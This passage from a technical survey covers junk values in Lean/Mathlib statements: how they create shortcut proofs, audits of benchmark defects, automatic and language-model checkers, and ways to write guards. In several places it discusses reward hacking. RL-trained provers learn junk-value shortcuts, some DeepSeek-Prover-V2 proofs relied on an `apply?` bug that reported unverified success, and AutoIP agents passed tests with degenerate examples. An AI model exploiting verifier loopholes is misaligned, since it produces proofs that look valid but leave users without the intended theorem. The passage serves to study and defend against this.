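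A separate veto covers trivial lemmas, but the instructions count a lemma as trivial only if it is a tautology, a restated hypothesis or provable by mechanical rewriting. They explicitly exempt lemmas that a single tactic such as `norm_num` proves, on the grounds that isolating a useful fact is worthwhile. Since `norm_num` evaluates 0/0 as 0, the exemption can include lemmas that are easy only because of a junk value.

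This matters little for lemmas, because Lean checks that together they imply the theorem. If a junk value makes a lemma too weak, the derivation fails. A shortcut in the theorem itself is a greater risk, though other parts of the reward give some protection. A sketch needs at least three lemmas, and the model rejects any sketch whose strategy contradicts the ordinary-language proof. If the ordinary-language proof of `algebra_56552` counted strings, a sketch that only derived a contradiction at n = 0 would fail both requirements.

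The protection is weaker once the system is in use, because a different language model writes the natural-language proof from the Lean statement, and that proof may already contain the shortcut. The prover that fills in the lemmas has a separate reward of 1 or −1, which does not take junk values into account.

### Does training on misformalized statements do harm?

Hubert and colleagues, who developed AlphaProof, turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, translating each problem several ways to make it likelier that at least one translation was correct. They consider every translation a useful training instance "regardless of its fidelity to the original natural-language problem", because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it. They report that AlphaProof often settled the incorrect ones quickly and that some were interesting problems in their own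 right.

Incorrect translations were probably common. In a test on 50 representative olympiad problems, the final translation system got 60% right at the first attempt, but only 33% of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof still kept improving on hand-formalized benchmarks as it trained. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The errors evidently did not stop it from learning to prove real theorems, but they may have slowed it down. The paper does not compare it with a prover trained only on faithful statements.

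The illustration supports Hubert and colleagues in one respect. If the guard were restored, the prover would find a proof in only 3% of rounds, so it would learn nothing from most of the rounds in which it now learns the shortcut.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues are more worried because they expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find and exploit any loophole in verification that raises the reward. They cite a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. The command `apply?`, which searches the library for a lemma that fits the goal, could report success although no complete proof had passed the kernel. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

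The case is only indirect evidence about junk values, because the bug was in the software, not in a formal statement. It also doesn't show whether the prover used the bug more as training went on. But if a prover can come to rely on an obscure bug, it will probably also use junk values, which are documented and which `simp` can use.

Making stricter verification part of the reward, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues propose, would not help with junk values, because proofs that use them are valid. The check in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) would not help either. It looks for cheating by comparing the structure of the submitted code with the original problem, and a junk-value proof leaves the formal statement unchanged.

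The effect of training depends largely on what a prover carries over from one statement to the next. A prover could learn something about counting strings from `algebra_56552`, but the shortcut teaches it to set n to 0 in a hypothesis and call `simp`. On a faithful statement, this habit usually wastes one short attempt, though it is sometimes the right way to handle a zero case. On a flawed statement, it produces a proof that Lean accepts but that may have no bearing on the intended theorem. Such a proof helps people checking new statements, but someone who needs the intended theorem, as Tao did, has to correct the statement and start again.

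Shortcuts can also affect the model that translates the problems into Lean. To improve their model, Hubert and colleagues had it translate problems for which they already had a correct Lean version. AlphaProof, with little computing time, then tried to prove that each new statement was equal to the correct one, and the translations that passed became training data. But in Lean two statements are equal if each implies the other, and any two provable statements imply each other. So if AlphaProof could prove the correct statement, a translation that a junk value had made trivial would also pass. The limit on computing time confines this risk to fairly easy problems.

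### What nobody seems to have measured

We found no published measurement of how a prover's use of junk values changes during training. *Seed-Prover 1.5* gives detailed training curves but doesn't count the proofs that use junk values. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the prover's success rate on its training statements rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10, and the average length of an attempt fell from about 28,000 to 17,000 tokens (word fragments).

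ByteDance's researchers attribute the shorter attempts to better use of tools, and they found cases in which the prover located the key lemma sooner. Growing reliance on shortcuts could also produce more successes and shorter attempts, so these curves are consistent with both explanations. However, the prover also improved on 200 Putnam problems that the researchers used to track its progress, and shortcuts that work only on the training statements would not explain that improvement.

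A program can list the lemmas that a finished Lean proof depends on, so researchers could count how many accepted proofs at each stage of training depend on `div_zero`, `Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le` and similar lemmas. This count would be rough, because it would include harmless uses such as the one in the Putnam proof. Researchers could learn more by adding the missing guards to a set of flawed statements and comparing the prover's pass rates on the two versions as training proceeds. To measure harm, they would have to train two copies of the same prover, one on the flawed statements and one on the corrected ones, and then test both on faithful statements that neither had seen.

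## How common are these defects in datasets, and what do automatic checks catch?

Researchers would have to find the flawed statements before they could train one prover on them and another on corrected versions. Thousands of statements are too many to read closely, so programs have to do most of the searching. In the largest search so far, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran 12 checkers over 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks and obtained 4,833 findings. Most of these are missing guards, which do not always make a statement wrong.

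The 13 versions contain 10,318 problems, but many problems appear several times. Seven versions are editions of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems taken mostly from competitions. One of these, miniF2F-v2s, is a corrected edition from *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025). The audit also covers ProofNet and its corrected version, ProofNet#, from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024). The table shows eight of the versions. "Analytic domain" means a square root, logarithm or inverse whose input may lie outside the ordinary domain. A proven issue is one that a checker has established mechanically.

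| Version | Problems | Findings | Division by zero | Natural subtraction | Integer division | Analytic domain | Proven issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | 3,250 | 1,127 | 582 | 423 | 351 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 81 | 7 | 6 | 19 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| ProofNet# | 371 | 67 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| miniF2F, a 2023 edition | 488 | 79 | 14 | 19 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
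| miniF2F, the same edition today | 488 | 135 | 34 | 24 | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| miniF2F-v2s | 488 | 181 | 45 | 29 | 15 | 28 | 8 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All 13 versions | 10,318 | 4,833 | 1,518 | 796 | 538 | 540 | 398 |

Of the 398 proven issues, 199 are axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with its prover. These have nothing to do with junk values. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover can cite it instead of proving anything. The example that Ammanamanchi and colleagues give asserts that −1 < −a/(1 + a) for every real a > −1. This is true, but it should have been stated as a theorem to prove, not as an axiom.

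Of the other 199 proven issues, 79 are counterexamples. Most of the remaining 120 are probably vacuous statements, but the published counts do not break them down or show how many of the 199 involve junk values. FormalMATH accounts for 141 of the 199. These affect at most 2.5% of its problems, but the checkers can prove only certain kinds of error.

### How the checkers look for a missing guard

For division, subtraction and similar operations, the checkers work in four steps:

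1. Lean works out the type of every expression in the statement, which settles, for example, whether a minus sign means subtraction in ℕ or in ℝ.
2. The checker goes through the statement and stops at each operation on its list.
3. It states the guard for that operation as a goal. The goal is b ≠ 0 for a/b, b ≤ a for a − b in ℕ, 0 ≤ x for √x, and 0 < x for log x.
4. It tries to prove the goal from the theorem's hypotheses with three tactics. `assumption` looks for the guard among the hypotheses, `simp` simplifies, and `omega` does linear arithmetic with integers. If all three fail, the checker reports a finding.

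A theorem with the hypothesis 0 < b for a natural number b passes, because `omega` can derive b ≠ 0. In problem 5164 of FormalMATH, the guard for b² − 4b is 4b ≤ b², which is false at b = 1, so the checker has to report it. The checker would also have reported Erdős Problem 480, because that problem needs the guard n ≠ 0, which no tactic can derive from m ≠ 0.

However, Ammanamanchi and colleagues estimate that their tactics prove only about 60% of valid guards. The tactics tend to fail when the guard is part of a type, such as the type of positive reals, or part of a definition elsewhere in the file.

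A missing guard can also be harmless. For example, the checker would report the law (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which Mathlib deliberately states without requiring c ≠ 0.

The list of operations is also short, covering division, remainders, inverses, subtraction in ℕ, conversion from integers to natural numbers, square roots and logarithms. A separate check looks for integer divisions such as 1/4 that rounding changes, the error that turned Tao's exponent 3/2 into 1. There is no check for infinite sums, integrals, derivatives, suprema or dimensions. The checker would flag the claim that the harmonic series sums to less than 1, but only because its first term is 1/0. Writing the terms as 1/(n + 1) would remove that warning, but the claim would still be provable.

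Two comparisons in the table show that findings track errors only loosely. Between the 2023 edition of miniF2F and its current version, proven issues fell from 13 to 6 while findings rose from 79 to 135. For ProofNet, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* reports formalization mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries, or 31.8%, in the Lean 4 versions then in circulation, but the checkers proved only five issues in one of those versions. After people corrected the mistakes, findings fell only from 82 to 67. Evidently, most of the mistakes did not involve a missing guard, and leaving out a guard usually did not make an entry wrong.

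### Filtering the findings with a language model

To remove false alarms, Ammanamanchi and colleagues give each finding to a language model, which checks the surrounding code for a guard that the tactics missed. The model's instructions include facts such as that a prime number is at least 2, but they also include the false claim that "`Odd p` alone does not imply" p ≠ 0. Since 0 is even, an odd number is never 0. A model that followed this instruction would keep a false alarm about division by an odd number.

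To test the filter, the researchers labelled 55 findings from ProverBench by hand. Of these, 42 were real, meaning the guard was missing, and 13 were false alarms. In the results below, precision is the share of the findings a model kept that were real, and recall is the share of the real findings that the model kept.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False alarms kept | Real findings dropped |
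|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 83.3% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 17 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3 cannot have kept 17 false alarms if the set contained only 13. GPT-5.2's percentages fit a set of 42 real findings and 13 false alarms, while those of Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 fit a set of 37 real findings and 17 false alarms. The researchers may have combined results from two versions of the labelled set. If so, the models were not all tested on the same set, and the small differences among the top three don't show which is better.

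The filter's benefit is modest. GPT-5.2 was right on 81.8% of the 55 findings, while keeping all of them would have been right on 42, or 76%. A finding counts as "real" if the guard is missing, even if its absence doesn't change the theorem.

Filtering with GPT-5.2 reduced the findings on the whole of ProverBench from 427 to 277. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that every known real finding survived, which is hard to reconcile with the test, where the same model dropped 7 of 42 real findings from the same benchmark. The original 427 also don't match the main count for ProverBench. They include 187 findings for division by zero and 89 for natural subtraction, while the main count gives 81 and 7. Perhaps the two counts come from different versions of the checkers. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 35% reduction should not be applied to the main count.

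### Trying to prove the opposite

A prover can test a statement more directly by trying to prove its negation. For a theorem of the form "every x with property H also has property C", the negation is "some x has H but not C". A proof of the negation shows that the formal statement is false, whatever the reason.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, applied this test to a training set. Lean-Workbook-Plus contains about 82,000 problems that a machine translated into Lean. Their prover tried to prove and to disprove each one, at first for no more than 50 seconds and in later rounds for up to an hour. After more than 21,000 days of processor time, the results were:

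| Result | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 10,880 | 13.1% |
| Disproved | 3,195 | 3.9% |
| Neither | 68,200 | 83% |

At least 3.9% of the statements were therefore false. Of the statements the prover settled, 23% were false, but this is a poor estimate for the whole set because refuting a statement at x = 0 can take far less work than proving a hard theorem. Wu and colleagues think the unsettled statements need longer proofs. Some may also be false but hard to refute. Provers have improved greatly since 2024, so a current one would probably settle many more.

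The test cannot detect statements that are too easy. A vacuous theorem has no counterexample, so it would count among the 10,880 the prover proved. Wu and colleagues noticed a large group of problems that took almost no processor time, but they did not investigate how many were easy by mistake.

A failure to prove a statement is weak evidence that it is false. In one check in *MathlibLemma* (2026), a collection of machine-written lemmas, experts proved 79 of 94 lemmas that models had left unproved. In its main audit, the experts analysed 31 failures. They attributed 25 to missing hypotheses or other omissions and judged 5 of the lemmas false, often because of "degenerate default cases". The last one needed too much additional work to settle. These experts were testing whether the lemmas were provable, so they would have passed a lemma that was true only because of a junk value.

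No comparable audit of NuminaMath-LEAN, a newer and larger training set, seems to have been published. According to *Ax-Prover* (2025), it has about 104,000 problems, and a model translated 80.7% of them into Lean. Kimina-Prover proved 25% during its reinforcement learning, people proved another 11%, and 64% have no proof. *Ax-Prover* treats these groups as increasingly difficult, but they also partly reflect the quality of the translations, because false statements can only be in the unproved group and statements with a shortcut are more likely to be among those Kimina-Prover proved.

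### Counterexamples and contradictions

Two of the checkers in the 2026 audit look for definite errors instead of missing guards. The first tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, to find a case where the hypotheses hold but the conclusion fails. This works well for errors caused by truncated subtraction, such as the false claims about t² − 12t + 180 and 7^k − 3^n, which both fail at small values. It is much less useful for real numbers, because Lean has no general procedure for deciding whether two real numbers are equal, so it could miss the false claim that x/x = 1 for every real x.

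This checker reported three counterexamples in miniF2F-v2s, but Ospanov and colleagues say they provide a formal proof for every problem in their corrected benchmark. A statement cannot have both a valid proof and a valid counterexample, so the researchers may have examined different releases, or one of the reports is wrong about these problems.

The second checker looks for vacuous statements by trying to refute the hypotheses with `omega` and `simp`. It easily finds a contradiction between x < 0 and x > 0, but it may miss the one in `algebra_56552`, because that hypothesis covers every n and the contradiction appears only at n = 0. A statement that passes this check may therefore still be vacuous.

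A simpler kind of check looks only at the form of a statement. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems that language models translated into Lean, comes with eleven patterns for suspicious code. One matches theorems whose conclusion is just `True`, which DeepSeek-R1 tended to write. Another matches claims that don't restrict x, such as "there exists x such that x = x", which GPT-5 was more prone to write. Lean accepts both kinds of statement. These patterns find translations that have lost their content, but they would not match "there exists a real x such that 1/x = 0", which does restrict x and is easy to prove only because Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0.

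### Asking for an example

Non-vacuity tests require positive evidence that a theorem's hypotheses can hold. AutoIP has 503 tasks of this kind, which ask for a case where the hypotheses hold and one where they fail. Clason and colleagues generated the tasks without using AI, and AI agents then had to prove in Lean that each case works. For `algebra_56552`, finding a case where the hypothesis holds would be impossible, since no sequence satisfies it. The task would stay open, and someone would have to find out why.

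The tests did expose a faulty theorem, though its fault lay in the literature and had nothing to do with junk values. The theorem concerns methods for recovering an unknown x from measurements with an error of at most δ. It assumes that for every ρ > 0, and for every x in a certain set of size ρ, the method's error is at most

c · δ^(ν/(ν+1)) · ρ^(1/(ν+1)),

where c and ν are fixed. From this it concludes that the method converges to the correct answer as δ shrinks.

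The assumption is much stronger than it looks, because x = 0 belongs to the set for every ρ. The bound approaches 0 as ρ does, so the method must return exactly 0 for all measurements no larger than δ. Tikhonov regularization, a standard method, does this with a finite parameter only when the measurements are themselves 0. One of the sources for AutoIP nevertheless used the theorem to prove that Tikhonov regularization converges.

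The agents first passed the test with a degenerate example in which the measurement is always 0. When Clason and colleagues later required non-trivial examples, this was the only theorem for which the agents still used the zero operator. An AI reviewer then worked out why, and the researchers removed the theorem.

The strictness of the task therefore matters. Junk values can also let an agent pass a non-vacuity test with an example that violates the intended hypothesis. If the hypothesis requires non-negative terms to sum to less than 1, the agent could offer the series 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which diverges and so has a default sum of 0. Non-vacuity tests also don't detect hypotheses that are satisfiable but too strong, such as the one in AutoIP's dimension lemma.

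Definitions need their own tests. The repository behind *Formal Conjectures* includes 2,144 test statements, many of them simple facts that should follow from a correct definition. The statement that the integers have polynomial growth would have been a suitable test for the faulty definition of polynomial growth, which only finite groups could satisfy. It is true in ordinary mathematics but would have been unprovable under that definition. Such a test works only if its author thinks of a case that the mistake affects.

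### Language models as reviewers

None of these checks compares a formal statement with its informal original, and neither do tools that compare a submitted proof with the given Lean statement. Researchers have used language models for that comparison.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested several language models on 92 problems from four benchmarks, chosen because earlier corrections and reports had established which ones contained errors. For each problem, the model received the informal and formal versions and answered six questions, one for each category of error. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.30, so about seven in ten of the errors it reported were false alarms. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.24.

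Claude's accuracy over all 552 answers was 68.1%. Its scores imply that the right answer was "no error" about 85% of the time, so always answering "no error" would have been more accurate. A model with such high recall is still useful for deciding which statements people should read first, if they have time to check many false alarms.

The models scored lower on some categories relevant to junk values than on others. The researchers score each category by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude scored 0.51 on specification errors, which include missing guards, and 0.33 on domain mismatches, which include truncated subtraction.

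Another method is to have one model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and another compare the result with the original problem. Ospanov and colleagues tested this on Herald, a model that translates problems into Lean. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the automatic judge rated about 97% of the translations of miniF2F correct, while Lean experts accepted about 66%. Part of this gap may arise because the experts examined only the first translation that compiled. When Herald had a single attempt, the judge was too strict on the test problems, approving 49.6% of the translations while the experts approved 55.3%.

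Translating back is particularly poorly suited to finding junk values. The Lean expression `b^2 - 4 * b + 5` is likely to be translated as b² − 4b + 5 whether b is an integer or a natural number. The second model would then compare two identical formulas and miss the truncation.

More recent models have done better in a different setting. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 research papers. Team members experienced in Lean reviewed every statement, and then Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol audited each one. The models found mistakes that the reviewers had missed in 11 of the 50 formalizations.

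For another seven papers, the audits found assumptions missing from the published theorems themselves. In one, a bound contains the logarithm of a quantity that can be 1. The logarithm is then 0, so the bound would require a positive number to be at most 0. Mathematicians would silently exclude this case, much as they exclude division by 0.

The instructions may explain some of the success. They encouraged the models to test special cases in Lean and to look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof, which would reveal a faulty statement. A reviewer who tries to prove the theorem can find a junk value that isn't apparent from reading the statement. Browning and colleagues do not report how many of the models' objections people rejected, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Since the release, outside teams have submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, and nobody has found another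 misformalization.

Clason and colleagues found that AI reviewers can also disagree widely with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol raised about 300 objections to the code quality of AutoIP. Claude Opus 5, which had written the code, acted on just over half of them, then raised over 450 further objections to the revised version in a new session. Its reviews of meaning were more consistent. It flagged 17 of 224 formal statements or definitions as not matching their informal versions. After the researchers reorganized the library so that each statement or definition could be read separately, three rounds of review by the newer Claude Opus 5.5 flagged one mismatch in total. Both the reorganization and the better model may have helped.

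Human review also continues to find errors. Browning and colleagues report that contributors to the *Formal Conjectures* repository had merged 511 corrections of misformalizations by 2 October 2026, compared with the 291 categorized in *Formal Conjectures*.

### How much do the defects change scores?

Repairs can raise a prover's score, as with the 20 unprovable problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected, or lower it, as with ProofNet. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of miniF2F's Lean statements and measured both effects.

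They found 16 problems that were unprovable as written and 169 that were easier than the originals, 81 of them so much easier that the researchers called them excessively simplified. Five provers then attempted the old and new versions. The results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the 244 test problems, with 32 attempts each, show how the effects combine:

| Group of test problems | Number | Solved before | Solved after |
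|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable as written | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |

The prover gained 5 problems and lost 17, a net loss of 12. Its overall score fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop of about 13 problems. The other four provers' scores also fell, and Goedel-V2, the strongest of them, dropped from 82.0% to 74.2%. In the old miniF2F, statements that were too easy therefore raised scores more than impossible statements lowered them.

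Junk values probably account for only part of this. Ospanov and colleagues attribute the easier statements mainly to omitted parts of the problem, extra assumptions that help the proof, and wrong types, and the unprovable ones to errors such as missing brackets or the wrong Mathlib function. However, *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) had already noted that truncated subtraction affected one of the benchmark's problems, from the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad.

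## How should an author write a statement so that junk values cannot matter?

Some of the repairs to miniF2F took only one added condition. In one problem that Ospanov and colleagues corrected, a real number r satisfies

∛r + 1/∛r = 3,

and the task is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version writes the cube root as a power with exponent 1/3. For a negative base, Mathlib's power function returns the real part of a complex root, so (−8)^(1/3) is 1 instead of −2. In a textbook, no negative r satisfies the equation, because both terms would be negative. In Lean, two negative numbers satisfy it, about −143.6 and −0.45, and the conclusion fails for both. A guard repairs the statement:

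```
-- before
(h₀ : r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) = 3)
-- after
(hr : 0 ≤ r) (h₀ : r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) = 3)
```

The guard excludes no intended solutions here, since the informal equation already rules out negative numbers. Ospanov and colleagues also describe a version that excludes "the only possible negative root", but an author who uses that version has to exclude both negative roots.

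Guards are appropriate for inputs the author meant to exclude. If truncation or rounding changes the result for inputs the author meant to include, the statement needs a different type or formula.

### Adding a guard

The theorem `algebra_56552` needs the same guard in two places, because its hypothesis and its conclusion each have their own "for all":

```
-- before
(ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : ∀ n, n ∣ a n
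-- after
(ha : ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
  ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → n ∣ a n
```

The value a₀ is now unconstrained, and nothing depends on it. The author can keep the type ℕ for the other values because the condition forces them to be natural numbers.

An author can also put the guard into the type. Clason and colleagues do this in AutoIP for Tikhonov regularization, which uses the expression 1/(λ + α) with λ ≥ 0. Their Lean statement gives α the type `Set.Ioi (0 : ℝ)`, the real numbers greater than 0, so the denominator can't be 0. The statement converts α to an ordinary real number before calculating with it.

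That conversion matters because a restricted type can have junk values of its own. The positive integers ℕ+ would keep n = 0 out of `algebra_56552`, but 1/5 equals 1 in ℕ+, as Meiburg pointed out in the discussion of Voss's guide. So the type is a safe guard only if the statement doesn't subtract or divide inside it.

### Converting before subtracting or dividing

In the problem about 7^k − 3^n, the difference is −32 at the intended answer, so the author needs a type that contains −32:

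```
-- before
7^k - 3^n ∣ k^4 + n^2
-- after
(7^k - 3^n : ℤ) ∣ (k^4 + n^2 : ℤ)
```

The variables k and n can remain natural numbers. Problem 5164 of FormalMATH needs the same change for both of its sets:

```
-- before
{x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
-- after
{x : ℤ | ∃ b : ℤ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

If the first set is changed to {x : ℤ | ∃ a : ℤ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1}, it is a proper subset of the second, as claimed. The condition 0 < a has to stay because without it, a = 0 would put 1 into the first set and make the two sets equal.

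One type annotation is usually enough to make Lean subtract in the integers. For natural numbers a and b, `(a - b : ℤ)`, `(a : ℤ) - b` and `a - (b : ℤ)` all convert both numbers before subtracting. Converting the difference afterwards does not help, because natural-number subtraction has already replaced any negative result with 0. The surrounding expression can also determine the type. Lean's documentation page *Natural numbers* defines a function f that subtracts 1 from an integer. Lean evaluates f(3 − 5) as −3 because f expects an integer, so Lean reads 3 and 5 as integers.

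Division works the same way. To ask for the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9, the author can keep n in ℕ and divide in the rational numbers ℚ:

```
-- before
IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5
-- after
IsLeast {n : ℕ | (1/2 : ℚ) < n/9} 5
```

*The exponent 3/4 for the exceptional sets of the equations K/n=1/x+1/y+1/z* (2026) provides a research-level example. Its main theorems are about how many n from 2 to N have no positive integers x, y and z that satisfy the equation in the title. The Lean version states the equation in ℚ. If it used division in ℕ, K/n would be 0 for every n greater than K, and x = y = z = 2 would be a solution, since 1/2 is also 0. At most K values of n could then be exceptions, so an upper bound on their number would be nearly trivial.

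The same statement requires x, y and z to be positive. This guard happens to make no difference to the count, because if x were 0, 1/x would contribute nothing, and one can always restore the third fraction by splitting 1/z into 1/(2z) + 1/(2z). The guard still saves readers from working this out.

The rounding in natural-number division is not a defect when the source formula also rounds down. A formula in *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026) contains the floor ⌊(ai + m)/k⌋. In the Lean version, the AI system AxiomProver wrote this as plain division of natural numbers. An appendix explains that the two agree, so a reader who knows to look for rounding can see that it is deliberate.

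### Replacing the operation

Another way to avoid truncation is to move the subtracted term to the other side. For natural numbers, a = b + c holds exactly when the true difference a − b is c, and it is false for every c if a is less than b. Problem 5164 can therefore stay in ℕ:

```
-- before
x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5
-- after
x + 4 * b = b^2 + 5
```

At b = 1 this gives x + 4 = 6, so x = 2, which is correct. Similarly, 1/2 < n/9 becomes 9 < 2 * n, which needs no conversion to ℚ.

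Multiplying out a division needs more care, because the new equation can have a degenerate solution that the old one lacked. Consider the false claim that √2 is a ratio of two integers:

```
-- before
∃ p q : ℤ, (p : ℝ) / q = √2
-- after, but wrong
∃ p q : ℤ, (p : ℝ) = √2 * q
```

The first version is false in Lean even without the condition q ≠ 0, because setting q = 0 only gives the false equation 0 = √2. The second is true without that condition, because p = q = 0 satisfies it. So an author who multiplies out a denominator still has to state that it isn't 0. For an inequality, the author also has to state the denominator's sign, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

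Statements about counting often involve both subtraction and division. Olšák (2020), in *integer subtraction / rational division*, wanted to prove an equation of the form a/b = 2^(c−d), where all four numbers came from the sizes of finite sets. He found it hard to tell how Lean interpreted the expression. His lemma has guards for the denominator and for the order of two exponents, and it converts a number before dividing. He also asked whether he could reserve special symbols for truncated subtraction and rounded division, so that `-` and `/` would keep their usual meanings, and compared this to the change from Python 2 to Python 3. The natural-number equation a · 2^d = b · 2^c, with the guard b > 0, expresses his original claim without subtraction or division.

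### Stating that the value exists

For sums, derivatives and integrals, Mathlib has statements that combine the value with the fact that it exists. `HasSum f s` means that the series with terms f converges to s. With it, the claim that the harmonic series sums to less than 1 becomes false, as it should be:

```
-- before
(∑' n : ℕ, (1 : ℝ) / (n + 1)) < 1
-- after
∃ s : ℝ, s < 1 ∧ HasSum (fun n : ℕ ↦ (1 : ℝ) / (n + 1)) s
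```

Mathlib has similar replacements for other operations:

| Operation | Claim that a default can satisfy | Claim that includes existence |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite sum | `(∑' n, f n) = s` | `HasSum f s` |
| Infinite product | `(∏' n, f n) = p` | `HasProd f p` |
| Derivative | `deriv f x = c` | `HasDerivAt f c x` |
| Integral | `(∫ x, g x) = c` | `Integrable g ∧ (∫ x, g x) = c` |
| Supremum in ℝ | `sSup s = c` | `IsLUB s c` |

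For example, `HasDerivAt` with derivative 0 is false for |x| at x = 0. `IsLUB s c` means that c is the least upper bound of s, and it is false for every real c if s is empty or has no upper bound.

When a hypothesis mentions a value that may not exist, the author can add a separate hypothesis that it does. For example, the claim that if non-negative terms have a sum below 1, then each term is below 1 becomes true with the extra hypothesis `Summable f`, which means that the series converges.

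`HasSum` is the wrong choice for a series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, which converges only in a particular order. The author has to state instead that the partial sums approach log 2:

```
Filter.Tendsto (fun N : ℕ ↦ ∑ n ∈ Finset.range N, (-1)^n / (n + 1 : ℝ))
  Filter.atTop (nhds (Real.log 2))
```

### Letting sizes be infinite

AutoIP's lemma about perpendicular vectors needed a notion of dimension that can be infinite. Clason and colleagues now use `Module.rank`, whose values are cardinals, the numbers that measure the sizes of finite and infinite sets:

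```
-- before
(h : Module.finrank 𝕜 U < Module.finrank 𝕜 V)
-- after
(h : Module.rank 𝕜 U < Module.rank 𝕜 V)
```

If V is infinite-dimensional and U is finite-dimensional, the new hypothesis holds, so the lemma applies. The new version also omits the assumption that U has an orthogonal projection, because Lean can infer this from U being finite-dimensional.

`Set.encard` measures the size of a set as an extended natural number and gives every infinite set the size ∞, so `s.encard = 0` holds only for the empty set. Extended numbers still rely on some conventions. In the discussion of Voss's guide, Aaron Liu noted that −∞ · 0 equals 0 in Mathlib's extended real numbers. An author who switches to extended numbers to avoid one junk value should check how the rest of the formula handles infinity.

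### Too many guards, or guards in the wrong place

Adding a guard to every operation can weaken a theorem, because each guard is a hypothesis and some may be unnecessary. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an AI system for translating research proofs, requires a formal statement to match its source exactly, "neither adding assumptions nor dropping conditions".

Some superfluous guards are harmless. One edition of miniF2F, from the company Harmonic, includes a problem based on the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which one has to deduce from

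√(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) > 1/2

that −1 ≤ x < 1 − √127/32. The Lean version has three guards: x ≤ 3, −1 ≤ x, and 0 ≤ √(3 − x) − √(x + 1). Only −1 ≤ x is needed. Without it, x = −5 would satisfy the inequality, because Lean sets √(−4) to 0, but the conclusion would fail. The other two guards follow from the inequality in Lean, since violating either one makes the input of the outer root negative, and the root is then 0, which is not greater than 1/2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues fault another edition, whose inequality lacks the outer root, for leaving out the guard on the difference, though they concede that this may be immaterial. There too the guard follows from the inequality, because a difference greater than 1/2 is positive.

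The one necessary guard gives the prover half of the conclusion, −1 ≤ x. This is faithful to the source, because in a textbook that inequality also follows just from √(x + 1) being defined.

A guard does harm when it excludes cases the source includes. Suppose the formalization of the 7^k − 3^n problem had kept natural numbers and added the hypothesis 3^n ≤ 7^k, the standard guard for that subtraction. Truncation could no longer occur, but the hypothesis would also exclude the only solution, k = 2 and n = 4. The theorem would become true and would pass a check for missing guards, but it would claim only that no solutions exist among the remaining pairs.

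The position of a guard matters as much as its content. It belongs with the quantifier that introduces the variable, and it takes a different connective in each case:

```
∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = 0   -- false, as intended
∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 → 1 / x = 0   -- true: take x = 0
∀ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 → x / x = 1   -- true, as intended
∀ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 ∧ x / x = 1   -- false: fails at x = 0
```

The arrow means "if … then". In the second line, x = 0 makes the "if" part false, so the implication holds and the guard has no effect. This mistake is easy to make when formalizing Erdős Problem 480, which is about whether infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy an inequality. The condition "n ≠ 0 and the inequality holds" excludes pairs with n = 0, but "if n ≠ 0, then the inequality holds" is true for every such pair, so the problem remains trivial.

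The reverse mistake is to put the guard inside the existential when the guarded variable comes from outside it. For example, for every real b ≠ 0, some x satisfies x/b = 1. With b ≠ 0 as a hypothesis, choosing x = b proves this. If the author instead writes `∃ x : ℝ, b ≠ 0 ∧ x / b = 1`, the prover has to prove that b is not 0, which is impossible for an arbitrary b.

### Reviewing the statement

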